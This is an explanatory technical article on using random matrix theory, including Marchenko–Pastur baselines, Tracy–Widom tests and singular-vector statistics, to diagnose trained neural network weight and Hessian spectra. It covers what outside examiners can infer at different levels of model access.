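# Random matrix spectra of trained weights and Hessians as model diagnostics

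## Weight matrices, loss curvature and what an examiner can see

A neural network is a function made of many simple layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a table of stored numbers called its weight matrix, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result before passing it to the next layer. Training adjusts the matrices until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. The individual entries of the trained matrices have no obvious meaning.

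Random matrix theory describes how the eigenvalues of a large matrix behave when its entries are random. A freshly initialised network has random weights, so if the eigenvalues of its weight matrices follow a different pattern after training, the difference may reflect what training did. Researchers have used such differences to judge how well a model was trained, whether it overfitted, what structure it learned and which earlier model it came from. The question is which of these properties anyone, especially an outside examiner who has the weights but not the data, can read from the eigenvalues, and how reliably.

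### A weight matrix and its singular values

Suppose a layer takes M numbers as input and produces N numbers as output, one for each of its N neurons. Its weight matrix W then has N rows and M columns. (By convention N is at least M. If a layer has more inputs than outputs, one flips the matrix on its side, which leaves its non-zero singular values as they were.) Here is a very small one, with N = 3 and M = 2:

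```
      2  2                  5  4
W  =  1  0        WᵀW  =    4  5
      0  1
```

The input (0.71, 0.71) has length 1, and this layer maps it to an output of length 3. For the input (0.71, −0.71), which also has length 1, the two contributions to the first neuron cancel, and the output has length 1. All inputs of length 1 give outputs with lengths from 1 to 3. These two extremes, 3 and 1, are the singular values of W, the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions.

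A square matrix has eigenvalue λ if it stretches some nonzero vector by the factor λ without turning it. The matrix WᵀW above has eigenvalues 9 and 1, the squares of the singular values of W. Dividing it by N gives the correlation matrix X = WᵀW/N, whose eigenvalues here are 3 and 1/3. X is called a correlation matrix because each off-diagonal entry measures how similar two columns of W are. Dividing by N keeps eigenvalues comparable between large and small layers.

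Two eigenvalues are not worth plotting, but a layer with 512 columns has 512 of them, and their histogram is the layer's spectrum, or spectral density. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, drew such histograms for a small network that they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. In one layer of 512 by 512 weights, the eigenvalues before training filled a range from 0 to about 3.2 and stopped sharply there. After training, most of them still sat in a mass of about the same width, but several stood clear of it, the largest at about 7.2. The continuous mass is the bulk, its upper limit the edge, and the stragglers are outliers. (These figures are squared singular values without the division by N. Authors are not consistent about that factor, so eigenvalues from different papers may need converting.)

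Several single numbers summarise a spectrum. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. For the small matrix it is √(9 + 1), or about 3.16. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 3. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, 10/9, or about 1.11. The ordinary rank counts every non-zero singular value equally and is 2 here. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) explains that the stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and changes continuously with the matrix, which matters when weights are noisy. If every row but the first were zero, the rank would be 1, and adding 0.01 to a single entry of the second row would raise it to 2, while the stable rank would hardly move from 1. In the trained layer that Martin and Mahoney plotted, the Frobenius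 norm barely changed and the largest eigenvalue roughly doubled, so the stable rank fell by about half.

Multiplying every entry of W by 10 increases the Frobenius and spectral norms tenfold and the eigenvalues of X a hundredfold, but leaves the stable rank at 1.11. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) counts this property among the stable rank's advantages. The norms are scale metrics, while the stable rank is a shape metric, as is the exponent α, which describes how slowly the largest eigenvalues thin out. All of these metrics are data-free, meaning that an examiner can compute them from the matrix alone. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), for example, computes the singular values of a language model's last matrix, which turns internal states into scores for words, without running the model or supplying any text.

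### Test accuracy, overfitting and memorisation

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. People usually care about test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. The difference between training and test accuracy is the generalisation gap. (Martin and Mahoney use the same phrase for the tendency of networks trained on small batches of examples to do better than those trained on large ones.) A network overfits when it improves on its training examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones.

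*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks trained on randomly labelled data still reached zero training error. Their test error was no better than chance, since random labels contain no pattern to learn. The architecture, number of weights and optimiser were the same as for true labels. An examiner could therefore face two networks of identical design, both perfect on their training sets, one useful and the other worthless. Running them on fresh examples would show which was which in minutes, but it is much less obvious whether the examiner could tell from the weight matrices alone.

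The second network has memorised the answers to particular examples without learning a rule that would produce them. In the experiments of *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on unseen inputs. Networks can therefore memorise the same data in different ways, so any sign of memorisation in the weights would have to be a statistical regularity that many different solutions share.

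Memorisation does not always harm generalisation. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies training sets in which some labels follow a learnable rule and the rest are random. It measures memorisation error on the random labels separately from generalisation error on the rule, and one model can do well on both. Evidence that a network has memorised something is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that it generalises badly.

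### Curvature of the loss

A second family of spectra comes from the loss itself. Take the smallest network worth the name, with one hidden neuron and two weights:

output = w₂ · max(0, w₁x)

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It was for years a default choice in deep learning. Suppose the network has a single training example, with input x = 1 and correct answer 1. For positive w₁ the squared-error loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1, for instance at w₁ = w₂ = 1.

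The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to all the weights, and it describes how the loss curves around a given setting of them. For this network it is a 2 by 2 matrix. At w₁ = w₂ = 1 all four entries equal 1, so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 2 corresponds to the direction in which both weights grow together. A small step of length ε in that direction raises the loss by about ½ · 2 · ε², so a step of 0.1 raises it by roughly 0.01. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction in which one weight grows as the other shrinks, where the loss stays almost flat. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is called the sharpness.

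The Hessian's spectrum, unlike that of W, depends on the data. If both weights stay at 1 and the training example changes to x = 3 with the correct answer 3, the network still fits perfectly, but the sharpness becomes 18. Computing a Hessian requires the weights, a set of examples and a loss function. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers estimate its spectrum without constructing the full matrix.

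### The same function with different weights

If the two-weight network has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, an input of 2 becomes 20 after the first weight and 2 after the second, the same output as when both weights are 1. Negative inputs give 0 in either case. The two settings therefore compute the same function, as does any setting that multiplies w₁ by a positive number b and divides w₂ by b. This rescaling symmetry also holds for whole layers, because max(0, bz) = b · max(0, z) for positive b.

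The rescaling changes the diagnostics. The first weight matrix, here a single number, has ten times its former norm, the second has a tenth, and the Hessian's eigenvalues go from 2 and 0 to 100.01 and 0. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved the general version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. From any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, a rescaling can make the sharpness arbitrarily large without changing the network's predictions on training or test data. According to *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), a quantity that changes under such a transformation is a property of the particular weights, not of the function they represent.

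Multiplying a whole layer by b leaves shape metrics unchanged, but rescaling individual neurons can change them. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that each hidden neuron has its own independent scaling factor, so one can shrink a single neuron's incoming weights and enlarge its outgoing weights to match. Suppose the 3 by 2 matrix from earlier feeds a ReLU, and divide only its first row by 10. The eigenvalues of WᵀW go from 9 and 1 to 1.08 and 1, and the stable rank rises from 1.11 to 1.93. Once the next layer compensates, the network's output is the same as before for every input.

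How freely one can change a network's weights without changing its output depends on the architecture. Networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, two older S-shaped alternatives to ReLU, allow no continuous changes of this kind. Reordering a layer's neurons is harmless in any architecture, since it leaves the singular values unchanged. Attention, which transformers (the design behind current language models) use to relate one word to another, allows much more freedom. It compares a "query" and a "key" that two separate matrices produce. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey, shows that in the original attention formula one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting the key matrix. A suitable choice could make all the singular values of a full-rank query matrix equal to 1, erasing whatever pattern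 training had left in its spectrum without affecting the model's behaviour. The product of the query and key matrices would not change, so its spectrum is safer to examine.

This does not prove that the spectra of ordinary models mislead, since developers start training from conventional scales, follow similar recipes, and few have a reason to rescale neurons by odd amounts afterwards. But the claim that models with a certain spectrum tend to be good can only be an empirical one about how people usually train models. It cannot follow from the mathematics of the function alone, and someone could deliberately change the spectrum without reducing the model's accuracy.

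### What an outsider holds

Outside examiners have very different levels of access to models. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the terms that most later writers use. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as code, documentation and training data.

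| What the examiner holds | Spectra of the weights | Spectrum of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | None, with a partial exception for the last layer | None |
| Final weights | Every layer | Only for examples the examiner supplies |
| Final weights and earlier checkpoints | Every layer, and how each changed during training | Only for examples the examiner supplies, at each checkpoint |
| Weights, training data and loss | Every layer | The Hessian of the loss that training minimised |

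The exception in the first row arises because a language model's outputs reveal something about its last layer. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) infers from outputs alone that the internal state of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had at most about 4,650 dimensions, a figure OpenAI had not published. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how someone who sees the full list of raw scores for every word could recover the final matrix. Even then, it may not be possible to recover the spectrum. The scores stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates in the internal state that is undone in the final matrix, so the outputs alone do not determine the singular values.

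Using the examiner's own examples, as in the second and third rows, is better than nothing, and for a language model public text is easy to find. But the result is the curvature of a loss that training did not minimise, and changing one example raised the toy network's sharpness from 2 to 18.

An access agreement that covers checkpoints, the snapshots of the weights that developers save during training, may not give evaluators the weights themselves. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists checkpoints under black-box access, meaning that evaluators may query earlier versions of the model. They can then compare the versions' behaviour but cannot compute spectra. The term "white-box" is also ambiguous about training data. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box access, and *From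 Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes it, whereas the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes it. An auditor who reports white-box access may therefore have lacked the data needed to compute the Hessian of the training loss.

Most third-party evaluators of commercial models are in the first row. Moving them to the second would not require handing over the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, an auditor can run programs on the model but cannot copy its parameters. A program that returns singular values would suit this arrangement because a 4,096 by 4,096 layer has nearly 17 million weights but only 4,096 singular values.

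Anyone can download the weight matrices of an open-weight model, though usually not its training data, which puts everyone in the second row. They can plot the spectrum of every layer in an afternoon, but to interpret the plots, they first need to know what they would look like for untrained matrices.

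## What a random weight matrix looks like

If a layer's weight matrix W has N = 4,000 rows and M = 1,000 columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each column has a squared length close to 4,000, so each diagonal entry of X = WᵀW/N is close to 1. If the columns were also exactly perpendicular, X would be close to the identity matrix and all 1,000 eigenvalues would be close to 1. But random columns are only nearly perpendicular. A typical off-diagonal entry of X has magnitude about 1/√4000, or 0.016, but there are almost half a million pairs of columns, and together these small entries spread the eigenvalues over a range from about 0.25 to 2.25.

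The eigenvalues spread out more as the matrix gets closer to square. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives an example with ten observations of ten independent variables, each with variance 1. In a typical sample, the largest eigenvalue is 3.07 and the smallest is 0.003. The population eigenvalues are all 1, so this spread comes entirely from sampling noise, though someone unfamiliar with the theory might mistake it for real differences among the variables.

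### The Marchenko–Pastur law

If N and M grow while their ratio Q = N/M stays fixed, the histogram of the eigenvalues of X approaches a definite curve, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Its density is

ρ(λ) = Q/(2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

between the two edges

λ₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)²

and zero outside them. Here σ² is the variance of the entries of W. For the layer above, Q = 4 and σ = 1, so 1/√Q is one half and the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. The density climbs steeply from the lower edge to a peak at 0.45, then declines slowly to the upper edge. The mean eigenvalue is 1, because for any matrix the mean eigenvalue of X equals the mean squared entry of W.

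| Shape of W (σ = 1) | Q | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2,000 × 1,000 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 |
| 4,000 × 1,000 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 100,000 × 1,000 | 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

When W is square, the lower edge is zero and the density grows without limit near it. The singular values of W/√N are then easier to plot, and their histogram is a quarter circle from 0 to 2σ.

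The law requires independent entries with mean zero and the same finite variance. The entries need not follow a bell curve. For example, uniformly distributed weights give the same spectrum in the limit.

The shape of the matrix fixes Q, but σ² is usually unknown, even for an untrained layer. Martin and Mahoney found that the eigenvalues of the 512 by 512 layer described earlier stopped at about 3.2 before training, although their initialisation recipe nominally gives an upper edge of 4. The gap is probably there because the recipe also discards extreme values. Cutting a normal distribution off at two standard deviations leaves 77% of its variance, which would lower the edge from 4 to about 3.1.

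### The largest eigenvalue of pure noise

The edge λ₊ is a limit, and in a matrix of finite size the largest eigenvalue lands a little below or above it. Its distance from the edge, divided by the scale

s = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)^(4/3) / (√Q · M^(2/3)),

follows a lopsided bell curve called the Tracy–Widom distribution. With M = 1,000, M^(2/3) is 100 and s is 0.0086. The Tracy–Widom distribution for real matrices has a mean of −1.21 and a 95th percentile of 0.98, so the largest noise eigenvalue is about 2.24 on average and exceeds 2.258 only one time in twenty.

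Averages of random numbers usually fluctuate by an amount proportional to M^(−1/2). The largest eigenvalue fluctuates less, and Johnstone attributes this to repulsion between neighbouring eigenvalues, which limits how far any one of them can move. The smaller fluctuations make a strict test possible. In the example layer, an eigenvalue of 2.3 lies almost six scale units above the edge, which practically never happens by chance.

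In small matrices, an eigenvalue must exceed the theoretical edge by much more to count as evidence of structure under the same test. Johnstone gives the example of an eigenvalue of 4.25 from a 10 by 10 matrix, where the edge is 4. The Tracy–Widom approximation gives a 6% chance that pure noise would produce a larger value, so the eigenvalue falls short of the usual 5% standard. *Spectral gene set enrichment (SGSE)*, which uses the approximation on genetic data, reports that it holds well even for 20 variables and 5 observations, and for entries that are not normally distributed.

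A test of a whole model must correct for the number of layers. Among 100 purely random matrices, about five would have "significant" outliers at the 5% level, so the threshold for each layer should be nearer 0.05%.

### Signals too weak to show

The simplest model of a trained layer is noise plus one planted pattern:

W = noise + √N · θ · uvᵀ

where u and v are columns of N and M numbers with length 1. The matrix uvᵀ has rank one. It responds only to the part of an input that lies along v, and its output always points along u. Without the noise, X would have a single non-zero eigenvalue, θ², so θ² is the normalised squared strength of the signal.

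Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices*, worked out what happens to the largest eigenvalue when the noise has variance 1. If θ² is greater than √(M/N), the largest eigenvalue leaves the bulk and settles at

λ = (1 + θ²)(M/N + θ²) / θ².

If θ² is smaller, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge, as if the signal were absent. With M/N = 1/4 the threshold is 1/2. A signal with θ² = 1 gives an eigenvalue of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, outside the bulk. A signal with θ² = 1/4 leaves the largest eigenvalue at 2.25. (Putting 1/4 into the formula also gives 2.5, but the formula does not apply below the threshold.)

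Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi define a function D(λ) that depends only on the noise spectrum, and show that a planted signal creates an eigenvalue outside the bulk wherever D(λ) = 1/θ². Above the bulk, D falls steadily from √(N/M) at the edge towards zero. This produces the threshold, because the equation has a solution there only if 1/θ² is below √(N/M). In the example, D is 2 at the edge. For the signal with θ² = 1, D reaches the required value of 1 at λ = 2.5. The signal with θ² = 1/4 creates no eigenvalue above the bulk, because D would have to equal 4.

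Both signals are tiny in any single weight. With θ² = 1, the planted pattern changes a typical weight by about 0.03, compared with noise of about 1, and contributes a thousandth of the squared Frobenius norm. A histogram of the weights would not reveal the pattern, but the eigenvalue of 2.5 is some 29 scale units above the edge.

An outlier can show that a signal is present even when its singular vectors are only rough estimates of the planted u and v. At θ² = 1, the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give a squared cosine between the estimated and true directions of 0.6 on the input side and 0.375 on the output side. Both values fall to zero at the threshold, below which the leading direction of W contains essentially no information about the signal.

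Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved an earlier version of this result in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005), and the transition is often called the BBP transition after them. They considered many samples of data whose variance is 1 in all but a few directions, where it is larger. Such a direction becomes visible when its variance passes 1 + √(M/N), here 1.5, which is the same threshold as above. Their proof covered complex Gaussian data, and later work confirmed their conjecture that the threshold is the same for real-valued data.

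The problem had already confused economists. Johnstone recounts a 1989 simulation by Brown in which four hidden factors drove share returns, with settings calibrated to the New York Stock Exchange. Analysts who looked at the largest eigenvalues found only one factor, the movement of the whole market. Harding later showed that the other three lay below the threshold for the number of shares and time periods in the simulation.

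A layer whose weight spectrum matches the Marchenko–Pastur curve may therefore still have learned something. Martin and Mahoney make the same point about layers that look random after training. The exact threshold is less certain for real networks because the theorem assumes that the signal is independent of the noise, while training computes its updates from the initial random weights.

### Estimating the noise and finding the outliers

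For real weights, σ² has to be estimated from the matrix itself, and the obvious estimate, the mean squared entry, includes the signal as well as the noise. Suppose the 4,000 by 1,000 layer contains unit noise and ten strong signals, each producing an eigenvalue of 20. The mean squared entry is then 1.19 and the apparent edge is 2.67. An eleventh signal with an eigenvalue of 2.5 would fall below that edge and be mistaken for noise.

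The remedy is to remove the eigenvalues that stand clearly above the provisional edge, estimate σ² again from the rest, and repeat until the largest remaining eigenvalue passes the Tracy–Widom test. In the example, the remaining 990 eigenvalues average just under 1, which moves the edge back to about 2.25. The eigenvalue at 2.5 now stands out, so the next round removes it too.

A 1% error in σ² moves the edge by 0.02, more than twice the scale on which the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates. As a rule of thumb, Martin and Mahoney suggest estimating σ² by subtracting the outliers' sum, divided by M, from the overall variance. In the example, this divides the sum of the remaining eigenvalues by 1,000 when only 990 are left. The estimate is therefore about 1% too low, the cut-off falls to 2.23, and the largest noise eigenvalue, at about 2.24, would be wrongly counted as an outlier.

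*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices based on Random Matrix Theory* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two other methods, which avoid the outliers from the start. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) discards the top and bottom fifths of the singular values and chooses the σ that best matches the rest to the corresponding percentiles of the Marchenko–Pastur law. Gaussian broadening smooths the histogram into a continuous curve and fits the theoretical density to it by least squares. In both cases, Nishikawa and colleagues then set the cut-off a little above the edge, using a percentile of the Tracy–Widom distribution.

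The two methods often give similar outlier counts, but they differ more where the bulk fits the theory less well. In the first layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, BEMA counted 226 outliers among 1,024 singular values, and Gaussian broadening counted 260. For the same kind of network trained on handwritten digits, the counts were 51 and 47.

Judgements by eye can differ by more. Martin and Mahoney trained a small image classifier ten times and pooled the spectra of a 4,096 by 384 layer. They counted nine outliers when they placed the edge where the bulk visibly ended, and eighteen when they chose it so that the curve matched the density just inside the edge. The extra nine were barely above the second edge. They preferred the second fit but noted that the choice is hard to make from a single training run, and they left open how to automate it. An outside examiner normally has only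 one run, so a count of outliers should come with the method that produced it and a second count from another method.

### Shuffling the entries

A simple control that needs no formula is to randomly shuffle the entries of the trained matrix and recompute the spectrum. Martin and Mahoney recommend doing this at least 100 times to get a stable estimate of the noise level.

Shuffling keeps every entry of the matrix, and therefore their mean and variance and the Frobenius norm, but destroys their arrangement, including any correlation between rows or columns. In a shuffled copy of the layer with ten strong signals, the outliers at 20 would disappear and the bulk would end at about 2.67, because the variance from the signals would be spread over all the entries. The shuffled matrix therefore slightly overstates the noise in the original, but it automatically has the right size and distribution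 of entries.

Some outliers survive shuffling. If the weights have a mean of 0.032 instead of zero, the constant part of the matrix is a rank-one signal with θ² = 1, which produces an eigenvalue of 2.5 however the entries are shuffled. Subtracting the mean first removes this outlier. A single very large weight can also produce an outlier that survives shuffling, but in the example layer the weight would have to be about 45 standard deviations in size. Large outliers that persist after shuffling are called correlation traps, and some researchers treat them as a warning of overfitting.

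The same shuffling control separates two causes of a heavy tail in the spectrum, the first of which is extreme entries. Entries can be independent but follow a power law, with density proportional to 1/x^(1+μ) for large x. According to Martin and Mahoney's summary, the usual bulk remains when μ is above 4, but the largest eigenvalue fluctuates more than Tracy–Widom predicts. For μ below 4, the largest eigenvalues no longer settle at an edge, and for μ below 2, the variance is infinite and the Marchenko–Pastur law no longer holds. Shuffling doesn't change these effects because the entries were already independent.

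The other cause is correlation. The weights can have an ordinary distribution but be arranged so that many directions are stronger than they would be by chance. Shuffling the weights then restores the Marchenko–Pastur curve. Martin and Mahoney use matrices with heavy-tailed entries to model strongly correlated weights, so a trained layer's spectrum can closely match that of such a matrix even if the layer has no extreme entries.

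The original and shuffled spectra can differ even without correlation between entries, if the rows have different variances. Suppose all entries are independent, with variance 1.8 in half of the 4,000 rows and 0.2 in the other half. The average variance is still 1, so the shuffled matrix has its edge near 2.25, but the original bulk extends to about 2.73. This can realistically happen because each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and the rescaling symmetry lets neurons have different scales without changing what the network computes. An examiner can check for it by comparing the norms of the rows.

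### Where the baseline breaks

A common alternative to independent entries is to initialise a square layer with a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates its inputs without stretching them, so all its singular values equal 1. There is no bulk of the usual kind, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that there is no detection threshold either. A planted signal with θ = 0.1 moves the largest singular value to 1.05 and the smallest to 0.95. In a square matrix of independent noise, a signal would need to be ten times stronger to have any visible effect. The Marchenko–Pastur curve is the wrong reference for orthogonally initialised layers, and an examiner who has only the final weights may have to infer the initialisation from them.

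Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, store their weights in a four-dimensional array that one must flatten into a matrix, and the spectrum depends on how one flattens it. A layer with 96 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 by 3 filters has 221,184 weights. For unit-variance noise, the upper edge is 2.39 if the matrix is 864 by 256, 2.60 if it is 768 by 288, and 1.45 if it is 2,304 by 96. Martin and Mahoney set convolutional layers aside. Nishikawa and colleagues flattened them and warned against arrangements that make one dimension too small.

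The final layer of a classifier is often very small in one dimension. Martin and Mahoney's image classifier ended in a layer of 192 by 10 weights, which has only ten eigenvalues. The Tracy–Widom test still works in principle. El Karoui (2003) proved in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* that the limit holds even when one dimension grows far faster than the other, and his simulations suggest that it is reasonable even when one dimension is small. But the estimate of σ² fails because, with one output per class, most of the ten eigenvalues may contain signal, leaving no bulk to fit.

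Language models commonly have large layers that are square or nearly so, and the spectra of random matrices with these shapes converge more slowly to their limit. Nishikawa and colleagues report known guarantees of convergence at a rate of N^(−1/4) when the matrix is far from square, but only N^(−5/48) when it is close to square. An examiner can compare the layer with a few hundred generated Gaussian matrices of exactly the same shape instead of relying on the limiting formula.

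## Which singular values carry learned information

Random matrix theory predicts how the singular values of a random matrix are distributed (the Marchenko–Pastur curve), how far apart neighbouring values are, and how the entries of the singular vectors are distributed. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) tests all three predictions on image classifiers. Its main example, MLP512, has three hidden layers of 512 neurons each. After 100 passes through CIFAR-10, MLP512 classified every training image and about 55% of the test images correctly. The paper also examines a wider network, a small convolutional network, and three networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19).

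### Three tests of randomness

After training, most singular values of MLP512's second hidden layer still formed a Marchenko–Pastur-like bulk with some larger values above it, as in the 512 by 512 layer that Martin and Mahoney plotted. This match is looser than a fit to the strict Marchenko–Pastur law, because Thamm and colleagues fitted the upper edge and the noise variance separately, whereas under the strict law one determines the other.

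The next test concerns the gaps between neighbouring values. The repulsion between neighbouring values makes very small gaps rare in a random matrix. To check this, one stretches the spectrum so that the average gap is 1 everywhere. The gaps s should then follow a formula called the Wigner surmise:

p(s) = (πs/2) · exp(−πs²/4)

Under this formula, fewer than 1% of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the average gap, compared with almost 10% if the values were scattered independently. Thamm and colleagues compared the observed gaps with the formula using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. The p-value is the probability that gaps from a random matrix would differ from the formula by at least as much. In the 22 trained layers they tested, the p-values ran from 0.16 to 0.99, so the test did not reject randomness in any of them.

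A related statistic covers longer distances by counting the singular values in a window ten average gaps wide. The variance of this count is about 0.9 for a random matrix and 10 for independently scattered values. The trained layers were again close to the random-matrix prediction.

Passing these gap tests is weak evidence that a layer learned nothing. The same gap statistics hold for a very wide class of random matrices, so the tests need no fitted noise level, but matrices with considerable structure can also pass. For example, the matrix described earlier, whose rows have unequal variances, departs from the Marchenko–Pastur curve, yet its gaps follow the Wigner surmise.

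Testing the singular vectors is more informative. A random matrix has no preferred directions, so each singular vector points in a random direction. The vector's m entries then follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m (about 0.044 for m = 512), which physicists call the Porter–Thomas distribution. Thamm and colleagues tested each vector against this distribution and averaged the p-values over 15 neighbouring singular values. Random vectors give an average near 0.5, as did most vectors in the trained layers. The average dropped only for vectors with the largest singular values, except in one convolutional layer where vectors at both ends of the spectrum failed the test. That layer's matrix had a rank of only 300, which makes the statistics less reliable. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2024), in *Random Matrix Theory Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, again found significant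 departures from randomness only at the largest singular values.

In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022), 14.3% of the singular vectors in a network's 1,024-neuron first hidden layer failed the test for randomness. These were the vectors with singular values above 2.3. The fitted Marchenko–Pastur edge was at about 2, so the two methods roughly agreed on the boundary.

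A learned direction whose entries follow a bell curve will pass the Porter–Thomas test for randomness. Thamm and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a network learns to imitate another whose weights are random. If the imitator has the same design and copies the other network perfectly, all its weights look random, and no spectral test could locate what it learned.

### Lazy and rich training

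A network can also learn while its weights hardly change. Multiplying its final scores by a large constant makes tiny weight changes have large effects, so the weights end training close to their starting values. This is called lazy learning. With a small constant, the weights move far from those values, which is called rich learning. Thamm and colleagues trained MLP512 with constants of 5, 1 and 0.5 and examined the second hidden layer.

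| Training | Test accuracy | Singular values | Vectors that fail the Porter–Thomas test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy (5) | 50.4% | Almost unchanged from the random start | None |
| Typical (1) | 55.2% | Bulk plus some large values | Those with the largest values |
| Rich (0.5) | 52.7% | Bulk plus more large values | Those with the largest and the smallest values |

The gaps between singular values matched the Wigner surmise in all three networks. The other tests also found no sign of learning in the lazy network, although its accuracy was about 50% on a task where guessing gives 10%. When Thamm and colleagues restored the initial weights of its second hidden layer, accuracy fell by eight percentage points to 42.3%. The changes that training made to that layer were too small compared with the initial random weights for the tests to detect.

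Subtracting the initial weights solves this problem. In the lazy network, the difference between the trained and initial matrices still had a mostly random bulk, but the singular vectors for its largest singular values failed the Porter–Thomas test. An examiner can use this method only if the developer supplies a checkpoint from the start of training.

### Removing values from image networks

Establishing which directions the network uses requires a more direct test, such as setting some singular values to zero, rebuilding the matrix from the rest and measuring the accuracy again. Staats and colleagues ran this test on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on pretrained AlexNet and VGG19, removing a layer's singular values from the smallest up. They found that test accuracy depended only on the largest values.

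The result was different when they shuffled some of the training labels, forcing the network to memorise wrong answers. In one convolutional layer trained on correct labels, they could remove about 90% of the singular values before training accuracy dropped sharply. With completely random labels, accuracy dropped sharply after they removed about 30%. The memorised answers depended on intermediate singular values whose vectors had passed the Porter–Thomas test, so a vector that looks random can still matter to the network.

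Removing those values can improve test accuracy. With 40% of the labels shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values raised it by up to 2.5%. Staats and colleagues gained more by also shrinking the values they kept, since noise inflates a signal's singular value. (In the planted-signal example from the previous section, a signal with a squared strength of 1 produced an eigenvalue of 2.5, and the correction turns 2.5 back into 1.) Together the two steps improved accuracy by up to 6%, but they did not help networks trained long past the point of fitting the training set, or VGG19 on test images. Choosing how many values to remove also required 2,000 labelled images.

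### Transformers

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) applied the same approach to the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block's attention part has query and key matrices, a value matrix that produces the content attention passes along, and an attention-output matrix that recombines the results. The block's feedforward part then uses an up-projection matrix to expand the internal state and a down-projection matrix to shrink it again.

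The query, key and value matrices had clear outliers above the Marchenko–Pastur edge, while the singular values of the attention-output matrices mostly stayed inside the predicted range. Later blocks of Pythia had more and larger outliers than early ones. Some matrices also had singular values below the lower edge, including Pythia's up- and down-projection matrices and Llama's key and value matrices.

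To test whether the outliers were related to language, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and found the main directions along which each layer's inputs vary. They then measured how closely each singular vector lined up with any of these directions. In BERT's up-projection matrix, vectors at both ends of the spectrum reached a cosine above 0.5, compared with about 0.12 expected for unrelated directions in 768 dimensions. The overlap was much lower inside the bulk.

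Pythia's training checkpoints are public, so the same measurement can be made during training. After 1,000 updates, the singular vectors with the largest singular values already overlapped with the inputs in every matrix type. The attention-output matrix in the tenth block later lost most of this overlap, so a matrix that looks random at the end of training may have looked structured earlier. The overlap at the smallest singular values appeared only late in training.

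In the removal experiment, Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values by size, split them into ten equal groups, and zeroed one group at a time in all matrices of one type. They measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens has a perplexity of 10. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity most for every matrix type. This is partly expected, because the largest values make up most of the matrix's norm. In Pythia's up- and down-projection matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle, even though it changed the matrix least. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports in the abstract of its final version that, in general, removing values outside the random baseline raises perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk.

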